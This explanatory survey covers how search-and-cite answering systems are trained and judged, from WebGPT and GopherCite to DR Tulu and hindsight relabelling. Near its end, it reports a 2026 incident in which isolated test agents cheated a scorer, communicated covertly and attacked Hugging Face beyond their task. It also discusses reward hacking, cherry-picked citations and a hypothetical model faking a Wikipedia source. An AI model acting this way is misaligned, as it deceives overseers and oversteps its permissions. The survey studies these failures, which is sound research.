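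The gap may be smaller than these counts suggest. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long. The experts' form also asked them to point out factual errors and unanswered parts of the question, so they would be expected to mention these more often. Still, a labeller who sees only a few extracts has little basis for saying what a complete answer would include.

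Support may also have decided fewer comparisons than its place at the top of the instructions implies. Xu and colleagues tested an automatic measure of how well an answer matches its sources. It agreed with the WebGPT labellers' ratings of factual accuracy in 69% of pairs, but with their overall preferences in only 50% to 54%, which is close to chance. The measure is imperfect, but a simple explanation for the difference is that when nearly every sentence in both answers has support, the answers tie on the most important criterion and labellers decide on the less important ones.

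The standard also depended on decisions about which sources to trust. In its post on the project, OpenAI raises the questions of what makes a source reliable, which claims are too obvious to need one, and how to weigh accuracy against coherence. The researchers had to answer these questions to write the instructions, and did not expect everyone to agree with their answers. But they saw little sign that WebGPT had learned the finer distinctions.

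### A supported answer that misleads

Suppose someone asks WebGPT whether carrots help people see in the dark, and it finds a reliable medical page and quotes two passages. The first says that the eye needs vitamin A to see in dim light, and that people who lack it see better at night once they get enough. The second says that carrots are rich in a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. WebGPT answers "Yes" and accurately paraphrases both passages. It does not quote the page's next paragraph, which explains that extra vitamin A does nothing for people who already get enough, as most readers do.

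The labeller rates the source as trustworthy, finds a passage supporting every claim, and sees a clear and relevant answer. Even the "Yes" is right for some people. The seven steps would reveal the problem only if the other answer happened to quote the missing paragraph. If both answers leave it out, the labeller prefers the clearer one, and the reward model is trained on that preference.

Training can favour such answers without the model planning to deceive anyone. Out of 64 browsing sessions, only some might quote the inconvenient paragraph. If labellers have tended to prefer a confident "Yes" to "It depends", the reward model will probably give its highest score to an answer from a session that left the paragraph out. It scores each answer separately, so an extract found in one session cannot lower the score of an answer from another.

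Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing, even when those references do not reflect the evidence fairly. They expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions, and suggest debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides, as a possible remedy. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022) expected that optimising for human judgements would go a long way towards making models truthful in the short term, but thought that WebGPT already showed signs of this objective breaking down.

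The training procedure creates an incentive to cherry-pick extracts, but there is little evidence that WebGPT did so. The paper cites WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into questions as an early sign. However, GPT-3 may have had this tendency before any labeller compared two answers, or WebGPT may have learned it from the demonstrations. Showing cherry-picking would require comparing the extracts with the pages they came from, before and after optimisation against the reward model, and the paper reports no such comparison.

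### What 73% agreement means

To monitor quality, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. If only one person in a pair called a tie, this counted as half an agreement.

A simple model shows what 73% could mean. Leave out ties, and suppose that each comparison has a correct verdict, which every labeller finds with probability p. If labellers make their mistakes independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

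p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so each labeller would be right about 84% of the time. By the same reasoning, if q is a researcher's chance of being right, then 0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.74, and q is about 0.85. On this model, the researchers who designed the task were hardly more accurate than the labellers.

It seems more likely that many comparisons had no single correct verdict. One answer may be fuller and the other easier to follow, and reasonable people can disagree about which matters more. Xu and colleagues' experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time, even though each was judging answers in their own field. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what the experts valued rather than to error.

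The assumption of independence hides a more serious difficulty. The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.16, because people who are usually wrong in the same way agree just as often as people who are usually right. Suppose that in some comparisons a persuasive reference misleads everyone, so that each labeller has only a 16% chance of choosing the better answer. Agreement stays the same however common these comparisons are:

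| Comparisons in which labellers are misled | Agreement | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 84% |
| 10% | 73% | 77% |
| 20% | 73% | 70% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |

The two kinds of error also affect the reward model differently. When 84% of labellers prefer the better answer, a well-fitted reward model scores it about 1.7 points higher. Independent mistakes narrow this gap but leave the better answer ahead. When a shared mistake leads 84% of labellers to prefer the worse answer, that answer gets the 1.7-point lead, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind only reinforces the error. The researchers' agreement with the labellers doesn't rule this out, since a misleading selection of quotes could fool both groups.

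### Errors that were hard to see

Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because labellers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, false statements that look plausible at a glance. Instead, they relied on earlier research showing that retrieving documents reduces hallucination, and on labellers rating WebGPT's answers about as factually accurate as the demonstrators'. These ratings are limited evidence because the labellers followed the same procedure and could have missed subtle errors in both sets of answers.

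The errors the researchers found were mostly slips in paraphrasing or combining sources, with few wild inventions. Such slips can be hard to catch because most of the sentence does match the source. WebGPT's answers averaged 6.7 sentences in Chen and colleagues' data, and labellers took an average of ten minutes to compare two answers. They therefore had about 45 seconds per sentence, including the time to read the references and give the ratings. The researchers also worried about users, who have less reason than a paid labeller to check anything. Citations make an answer look authoritative, and people already tend to rely too much on automated systems.

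Unreliable sources caused a different kind of error, such as the TruthfulQA answer that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Checking the answer against its source would not expose the error if the source contained the same claim, so catching it depends on how the labeller rates the source.

The researchers thought WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3 because Bing filters out some poor pages and because their instructions favoured trustworthy sources. They suspected that WebGPT still quoted bad sources on TruthfulQA because those questions differed so much from the ELI5 questions used in training. They proposed training on questions chosen to provoke this failure, but warned that they would then need to look closely at how labellers judge a source's trustworthiness.

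### False premises and weddings

In a small experiment, the researchers tested whether the wording of a question affected WebGPT's answers. They chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For chemtrails, the supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, the questions were whether they could really be harmful, what they are, and why the government sprays them. Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. The researchers then fact-checked the central and specific claims in each answer, and counted the answer as inaccurate if more than about a quarter of those claims were hard to verify. This check was stricter than the one labellers made in training, because it did not rely only on the references WebGPT had chosen.

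Affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones. The researchers call this suggestive because each model answered only 20 questions of each kind, so a single answer could change a result by five percentage points. Affirming questions may also be harder to answer accurately. If someone asks when Walt Disney will be reanimated, an accurate answer has to reject the premise, and a labeller might see that as failing to address the core question.

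The researchers also recorded whether each answer supported or rejected the mistaken belief. All three models rejected these beliefs more often than they supported them, and larger models did so more consistently. There was no clear evidence that the question's wording mattered. These results fit poorly with the paper's general remark that WebGPT usually accepts a question's assumptions, and they weaken the case for treating that habit as an early sign of cherry-picking.

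The wedding test examined assumptions in WebGPT's answers that the question did not suggest. The researchers asked the cloned 175B model "What does a wedding look like?" and read 64 answers. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American". Only four focused on another named culture: two on Croatian weddings, one on Vietnamese and one on Indian. Eight contained the caveat that there is no standard wedding, but seven of these still included at least one typically Western detail. The answers also often assumed a bride and a groom, with the bride's father walking her down the aisle. When the researchers asked specifically about Vietnamese weddings, the model usually described Vietnamese weddings.

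The cloned model learned from demonstrations, not comparisons, so the labellers' verdicts can't have caused its assumptions. The researchers name GPT-3's original training data, search results, the contractors and their own team as possible influences. But the reward model did not obviously correct the bias. It gave its highest score to an answer explaining that there is no standard American wedding, so best-of-64 would have picked that answer. Checking whether sources supported the claims would not have helped either, because a well-sourced statement about white dresses can still describe only some of the world's weddings.

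### Length in the released comparisons

OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, which let other researchers study what a reward model learns from them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that labellers only mildly preferred longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer matched their verdict 55.7% of the time. But the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on these verdicts were much more strongly tied to length. Across answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, while it correctly predicted only 61.5% of labellers' choices.

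The training records suggest how this happened. On most pairs, the reward model never learned to score the two answers very differently. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when it was wrong. A small bias in the verdicts could become the main thing the reward model learned, because length is easier to detect than a claim that goes slightly beyond its source.

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation with length almost disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. They got better results by adding examples that ranked a rejected but relevant answer above a good answer to a different question, which made content useful for predicting the preferred answer. The correlation fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

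Reinforcement learning against the original reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also ran reinforcement learning with a reward based on length alone. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, almost as often as the 58% for the learned reward. Any preference these judges have for length can't fully explain this result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length-only training did but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

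These results may not apply to WebGPT's own reward model, which was 25 times as large. In Chen and colleagues' data, WebGPT's answers averaged 160 words, compared with 119 for the demonstrators' answers. Xu and colleagues found that the longer answer won 57% of the time when labellers compared two model-written answers, but only 52% when one answer came from a demonstrator. In the comparisons that included a demonstrator's answer, labellers found the shorter answer more coherent 62% of the time. Length therefore probably explains little of WebGPT's advantage over the demonstrators.

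## Answering with sources after WebGPT: from GopherCite to deep research agents

WebGPT's labellers checked references claim by claim, but the reward model was trained only on their overall verdict. At about the same time, DeepMind developed GopherCite, which made the check part of the training. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to back each answer with one exact quotation. Labellers recorded separately whether the quotation supported the answer.

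### How GopherCite quotes

In GopherCite, a program sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gives the model long stretches of text from the results, so the model does no browsing itself. The model then writes a claim, the title of a document and a passage from it, separated by fixed symbols. Once the model opens a quotation, the program lets it write only text that appears in the retrieved documents, so it can't misquote. Even without this restriction, training had taught the model to quote perfectly about 75% of the time.

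Menick and colleagues showed Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotations, which avoided most of the work of collecting human demonstrations. Paid labellers picked out the good answers, and the team used about 5,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning.

In the comparisons, labellers judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported before saying which they preferred. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the labeller that the whole answer was true. Labellers who knew an answer was false had to mark it unsupported, so this standard was a little stricter than WebGPT's.

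Two published examples show why the researchers scored plausibility and support separately. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation contained the same claim, so the answer was supported, but it explained nothing, and labellers marked it implausible. When asked about the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a precise date in 1977. This answer was plausible but unsupported, because the quoted verse contained no date.

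The reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers. Half of its training loss came from predicting which answer labellers preferred, and half from predicting whether an answer was both supported and plausible. The table gives the share of answers that labellers marked as both. Natural Questions is a dataset of factual questions with short answers, and ELI5 is the set of Reddit questions that WebGPT used.

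| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 75% (n = 64) | 67% (n = 16) |

Human-written answers to the Natural Questions items, shown with supporting Wikipedia paragraphs, scored 83.5%. On those questions, best-of-64 did better without reinforcement learning, but on ELI5 reinforcement learning helped at every n. The tests used only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of 6 to 8 percentage points, so reinforcement learning's disadvantage on Natural Questions could be due to chance.

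### Declining to answer

GopherCite also replies "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best answer falls below an adjustable threshold. When the threshold was set so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, the share of attempted answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5.

These percentages leave out the good answers that the system withheld. For 100 questions of each kind, the figures work out roughly as follows:

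| | Good answers given | Bad answers given | Good answers withheld | Bad answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 70 attempted | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70 attempted | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

On Natural Questions, more than half of the refusals replaced answers that labellers would have accepted. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

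The threshold can only screen out answers that the reward model predicts labellers will reject. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite without refusals on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Labellers who saw the quotations marked 59% of the answers as supported and plausible. When labellers compared the same answers, without the quotations, with the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22% true and informative. Plain Gopher, which had no sources, scored 21%.

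Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The labellers' comments suggest that they knew such answers were false. One cause was that the training data did not cover edge cases such as slogans, satire and fiction, although the instructions did refer to truth. More fundamentally, the researchers think that probably no web page says Red Bull can't make wings grow, so GopherCite would have had nothing to quote in support of a true answer. A model that must always quote does better on myths that someone has debunked, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains.

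DeepMind then applied the method to conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that decides when to search and writes its own search terms. When Sparrow gave evidence, labellers judged 78% of its answers plausible and supported by that evidence. The same underlying model, prompted but not trained for the task, reached 61% when it had to search every time and 70% when it could choose whether to search. Some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations against outside sources and judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. Sparrow was not supposed to give medical advice, but people could still lead it to do so, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it often found convincing pages to support such answers.

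### Learning to search from the final answer

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow all needed people to judge answers. By 2025, many developers were training search agents without such judgements, on questions whose answers they already knew. The model searches, reads and reasons within a set limit, then gives a short answer. A program or another model checks that answer against the known one, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) gives the main reason for the change: good demonstrations of searching are hard to collect in large numbers, and rewarding the final result doesn't require any.

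*Search-R1* (2025) is an early open example. The model reasons in text, writes a search query between two special markers, receives the results and continues reasoning, repeating the cycle as many times as necessary. With the same search system and training data, two language models trained this way achieved average relative improvements of 41% and 20% over systems that only add retrieved text to the prompt.

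This kind of reward is attractive after WebGPT because it doesn't depend on persuading a labeller. But a model that reaches the right answer from a bad source or by a lucky guess gets the same reward as one that researched it properly. And few of the questions people ask have a single short answer to check against. Models trained this way were poor at writing reports. The 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 averaged 14.9 out of 100 on four tests of long answers.

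### DR Tulu, step by step

That score comes from *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a deep research agent directly on long reports and released its data, code and parameters. A deep research agent searches and reads many pages over many steps, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell one. DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the commercial agents are thought to be.

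At each step the model can think in text, call a tool or write its answer. Its three tools search the web, open a page and search scientific papers, and it can use them up to ten times per question. In the answer, it wraps each claim in a tag that points to the snippet of text the claim is based on.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 demonstrations. People wrote many of the questions, but OpenAI's GPT-5 produced most of the demonstrations, including the searches, reasoning and final reports. The researchers threw out demonstrations that had the wrong format or that wrongly answered a question with a known short answer.

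Reinforcement learning followed, on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. For each question the model writes several reports, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. Most of the score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria written for that one question. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

S = (sum of weight × mark over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

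A rubric for the earlier question of whether carrots help people see in the dark might have three criteria. The first, with a weight of 1, is met if the answer explains that people who lack vitamin A see better at night once they get enough. The second, also with a weight of 1, is met if the answer says that extra vitamin A does nothing for everyone else. The third has a weight of −1 and applies to answers that copy long passages from their sources. A complete answer in the model's own words scores 2/2, or 1. If it copies long passages, it scores 1/2. The misleading "Yes", which leaves out the point about extra vitamin A, also scores 1/2. Without the second criterion, the misleading answer would score 1/1, as high as the complete one.

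Who writes the criteria, and what they know, therefore matters a great deal. Before training, a program searches the web for each question and gives the results to a language model (GPT-4.1), which writes an initial rubric whose criteria stay in place throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also compares the new batch of reports, along with their search results, and proposes further criteria. Some of these reward a useful fact that only a few of the reports found, while others penalise a bad habit, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

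In one small trial, the researchers trained the model repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers were Python code. Nobody would have thought to forbid this in advance. The changing rubric came to include a penalty for irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer.

To limit the list's length, the program drops any added criterion on which all the reports got the same mark and keeps those that separate the reports most. This makes sense because a mark that every report shares can't make one report more probable than another. For the same reason, a mistake common to all the reports has no effect on training at that step, even if GPT-4.1 detected it.

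WebGPT's reward model scored each answer on its own. DR Tulu fixes this weakness by comparing a group of reports. If one report uses the paragraph about extra vitamin A, that information can become a criterion for all of them, but a person or model still has to find the paragraph first.

### The reward for citations

DR Tulu also had smaller rewards for correct formatting, for searching up to three times, and for citations. For the citation reward, a judge compares each claim with the snippets it cites. It marks support, r, as 1, 0.5 or 0 and relevance, p, as 1 or 0, then combines them as

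F = 2rp / (r + p)

A claim that its snippet fully supports gets 1, and one with partial support gets 0.67. An uncited claim gets 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. The reward is then

0.6 × (average F) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a real snippet)

An answer with one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim and one claim that lacks a necessary citation has an average F of 0.56 and earns 0.73. An answer whose citations are all real but support nothing still earns 0.4. The misleading answer about carrots would earn the full 1.0, since its sources support every claim. The citation reward applies the same standard that WebGPT's labellers used, so it also fails to penalise misleading answers whose claims are all supported, and only the rubric can make up for this.

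The citation reward turned out to matter little. The researchers used it for the first 650 steps of the main run, but when they split a run in two and turned the reward off in one half, the two halves gave comparable results.

### What the training achieved

Shao and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks of questions that call for long answers. ScholarQA covers scientific literature and also scores citations, HealthBench covers medicine, ResearchQA covers many academic fields, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics. The benchmarks' own model judges graded the answers using rubrics that people had written or checked.

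| | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (open, 30 billion parameters) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
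| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

Imitating GPT-5 accounted for 22 points of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added almost 12. DR Tulu and OpenAI Deep Research are closer than their average scores suggest. DR Tulu leads on ScholarQA and trails slightly on the other three tests, and two of OpenAI Deep Research's scores come from samples of only 100 questions. The gap between DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch is also partly due to the choice of test, because Tongyi DeepResearch gives no citations and gets zero for them on ScholarQA. DR Tulu is clearly cheaper, at about a fifth of a cent per ScholarQA question compared with about $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research.

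Changing the rubrics contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. Training with only the initial rubrics scored within about 2 points of training with changing ones, although the gap was widening as training went on.

### Where the labeller's judgement went

People did much less in DR Tulu's training than in WebGPT's:

| | WebGPT (2021) | GopherCite (2022) | DR Tulu (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
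| Questions | Mostly Reddit users | Existing datasets | Largely real users, filtered by a model |
| Demonstrations | Labellers | Gopher, with labellers choosing the good ones | Mostly GPT-5, with automatic checks |
| Criteria for a good answer | Researchers' instructions | Researchers' instructions | Mostly GPT-4.1, after a web search |
| Judging during training | Reward model trained on labellers' verdicts | Reward model trained on labellers' verdicts | GPT-4.1-mini |

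People still supply the questions, but otherwise they contribute mostly to testing, where experts write rubrics and decide what a good report should contain.

Unlike a labeller, an automatic judge does not tire after ten minutes, and it can mark thousands of reports against criteria that draw on more pages than any labeller would open. The judge doesn't have to be very capable. DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B, and when Shao and colleagues used that same model to write the rubrics and judge the reports, 1,000 steps of training still raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Checking a report against a specific criterion is much easier than writing the report, and WebGPT gave labellers references for much the same reason.

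But the judge reads the question, the report and one criterion at a time, and its instructions tell it to ignore everything else. If a report contains a false statement that no criterion mentions, the rubric score stays the same. The evaluation is now limited by what the rubric's author thought of or found beforehand, rather than by what a labeller notices while reading.

How much this matters depends on how specific the criteria are. A report can satisfy "Discusses benchmarks" with invented results, whereas "Mentions benchmarks A and B" commits the rubric to a fact. When a language model wrote rubrics from memory, only 22% of the criteria were specific in this sense. With search results, 56% were, and almost all of those were correct. The rest still required only a topic or a quality. Another language model with a search tool made these assessments, so they have similar limits.

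The researchers also tried replacing the question-specific rubrics with one general instruction for all questions. After 500 steps, the ScholarQA score had risen by 7 points, but the other three had fallen by 1.5 to 3.6 points, leaving the average almost unchanged. With search-based rubrics, ScholarQA rose by 9 points and only ResearchQA fell noticeably. The runs were short and the average scores differed by only a point or two, but the results fit the idea that training on a vague standard teaches a model to score well with one particular judge.

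Overoptimisation also remains a problem. The versions of DR Tulu that earned the highest reward in training were not always the best on the benchmarks. The researchers suspect that the model was partly learning the preferences of the training judge, which differed from the judges used in the tests.

For judging long reports, rubrics written and applied by models are probably better than tired labellers with ten minutes per comparison, and nobody has shown that they are worse for any task. But finding a mistake in the standard now requires reading the rubrics, and DR Tulu's training used about 9,000 of them, most of which kept changing.

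### Whether the citations support the claims

Many deep research products cite whole web pages, and these citations are harder to check than a quoted sentence. Shao and colleagues tested several systems on deciding whether a patient with a rare genetic disease might be eligible for a treatment. Medical experts helped to prepare 47 questions about 24 gene variants, and each system wrote a cited report. The researchers separately measured the share of the experts' key facts that the report recovered, the share of cited claims that the source fully supported, whether the report contained the right type of evidence, and whether it explained how its sources related to one another. When a system gave only a link, they had to download the page to check the claim.

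The systems ranked differently depending on the measure. Search agents built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered more of the experts' facts than DR Tulu did, but DR Tulu was competitive on the three measures of evidence. A report can cite its sources faithfully and still miss what a specialist would want to know. The test had only 47 questions, all from one area of medicine, so it can't settle which system is best, but counting only supported citations would have hidden the difference in how many facts the systems recovered.

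Journalists and fact-checkers have found similar failures in everyday chatbots. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get individual facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. The corrections were available by the second round, so a lack of sources can't be the whole explanation.

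Readers are unlikely to catch much of this themselves. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Citations were supposed to let users judge sources for themselves, but most users don't seem to check them.

### Live access to the web during training

Agents that learn by searching have usually needed access to the real web. WebGPT trained with live access, and Nakano and colleagues discussed the risk in their 2021 paper. WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and they judged GPT-3 far from capable of doing damage with those actions. A model that could also fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the answer then scored well, reinforcement learning would encourage this behavior even though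 no demonstrator had used it. Nakano and colleagues argued that the burden of proof for the safety of web access should rise as models become more capable, during training as well as after release.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor to examine the records. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, and some of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days.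 About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR found less evidence that they were trying to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

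This was a hacking test, not the training of a browsing agent, so it doesn't show that learning to search the web makes a model dangerous. But it is relevant to the 2021 warning in two ways. WebGPT's researchers were reassured by the argument that their model wasn't capable enough to do harm, which no longer holds for models like these. The agents also targeted the scorer to get a good score, much as the imagined model would have edited Wikipedia.

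OpenAI changed its rules over the following months. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This puts the burden of proof roughly where Nakano and colleagues wanted it, although OpenAI describes a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as something to work towards. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

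On October 23, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this work to offline environments. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the decision to a series of incidents. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, explains that the models now use a stored version of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further measures. The company's strongest models continually test the containment, a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

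A model can still practise choosing search terms, reading pages and citing them on a stored copy of the web, where it cannot alter real pages. But the copy goes out of date and contains only what someone chose to save. DR Tulu, a smaller project, instead trained with real calls to search services, which is easier to defend for a model with 8 billion parameters and three tools for reading. OpenAI's restriction covers only training and evaluation. The company points out that customers use its released models in different settings, after the models have completed safety training.

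## Hindsight Instruction Relabelling: changing the instruction to fit the output

A search agent that gets a reward only for a correct final answer learns almost nothing while all its attempts fail. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced Hindsight Instruction Relabelling, which adapts hindsight relabelling from robotics so that language models can learn from such failures.

### How relabelling works

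In robotics, a policy is the rule that chooses an action from the current state and the goal. Zhang and colleagues treat the language model as a policy and the instruction as its goal. The state is the question plus the text generated so far, and each action adds a token.

Training alternates between sampling and relabelling. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It samples at temperature 1, drawing tokens from its unaltered probabilities, so repeated attempts vary. In the relabelling phase, a script compares each answer with the known correct answer and changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" only if they differ. The model then trains on every pair of instruction and answer, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

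One training question lists six fruits and three musical instruments and asks for the number of fruits, with an instruction to answer correctly. Suppose the model counts everything and answers 9. Training it to repeat this answer under the original instruction would teach it to miscount. Hindsight Instruction Relabelling therefore changes the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, and the model trains to write 9 in response. If another attempt gives 6, the instruction stays the same, and the model trains to write 6 when asked for a correct answer. In testing, the model is only asked for correct answers.

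The loss has three terms:

loss = supervised + 1 × contrastive + 0.001 × entropy

The supervised term is the usual one for imitation, and lowering it makes each answer more probable under its new instruction. On its own, it might let the model ignore the instruction and give the same answer to both requests. The contrastive term discourages this. For a batch of n examples, let p(i, k) be the probability of answer i given the question and instruction of example k. The term is

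contrastive = −Σᵢ log( p(i, i) / Σₖ p(i, k) )

If a batch has two examples and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.2 under both, that answer adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. If the answer's probability under the other example falls to 0.05, it adds only 0.22. The entropy term is lowest when the model spreads its probability over many outputs, so minimizing it keeps the model from settling on one answer too early, after which sampling would find nothing new.

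### The test on 12 reasoning tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on FLAN-T5-large, a Google model from 2022, using 12 tasks from BigBench, a large collection of problems for language models. Ten of the tasks were multiple-choice. For each task, they trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. All the feedback came from the script and its answer key, so no person judged the answers.

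They compared relabelling with three other methods. The first used the same code and settings as relabelling but imitated only the correct outputs. The second was PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that WebGPT used, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third was supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers from the dataset. The averages below come from the paper's results for each task.

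| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | PPO | Correct outputs only | Relabelling | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 tasks | 27 | 35 | 56 | 68 | 64 |
| Tracking five objects | 16 | 16 | 16 | 61 | 17 |
| Tracking seven objects | 7 | 6 | 10 | 43 | 13 |
| The other ten tasks | 30 | 39 | 65 | 71 | 74 |
| Word sorting (one of the ten) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on correct outputs is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in their use of wrong answers. Relabelling led by almost 12 points on average, but more than half of that lead came from two tasks in which five or seven players swap balls and the model has to work out who ends up with which. Supervised fine-tuning did no better than guessing on those two tasks, although it trained on the right answers. It beat relabelling on the other ten.

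The ball-swapping scores may also vary a lot between training runs. The smaller FLAN-T5-base, trained with relabelling, scored 37% with five players but 68% with seven, even though the seven-player version is harder.

PPO's poor result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The researchers chose PPO's settings by trying 16 combinations on a single task. The best learning rate was the lowest of the four they tried, so an even lower one might have worked better. They also let PPO change only two of the model's layers. They acknowledge that its performance was unsatisfactory.

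Relabelling also needed careful settings. On a logic task with three objects, its accuracy fell from 92% to 48% without the entropy term. Without label smoothing, a standard technique that keeps a model from assigning too much probability to each training token, accuracy fell to 23%, below the untrained model's 33%. A model trained simply to imitate correct outputs reached 87% on this task. The researchers did not report results without the contrastive term.

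In principle, relabelling needs less from people than fine-tuning does, because someone can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. These tests don't demonstrate this advantage, because the script used the same answer key as fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used a script because human feedback is hard to collect. To use human feedback, they suggest turning a reward model's score into an instruction, such as a request for an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data.

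### When learning to fail helps a model succeed

If a multiple-choice question has k equally likely options, learning that one is wrong provides log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits of information, which is 0.58 bits for three options and 0.32 for five. Eight words can go in 40,320 orders, so learning that one order is wrong provides almost no information. This probably explains why relabelling did no better on word sorting than imitating correct outputs, and why the smaller model's score on that task fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. It doesn't explain why relabelling gained the most on the five- and seven-player tasks, where each wrong answer provides less information than on the tasks with three options.

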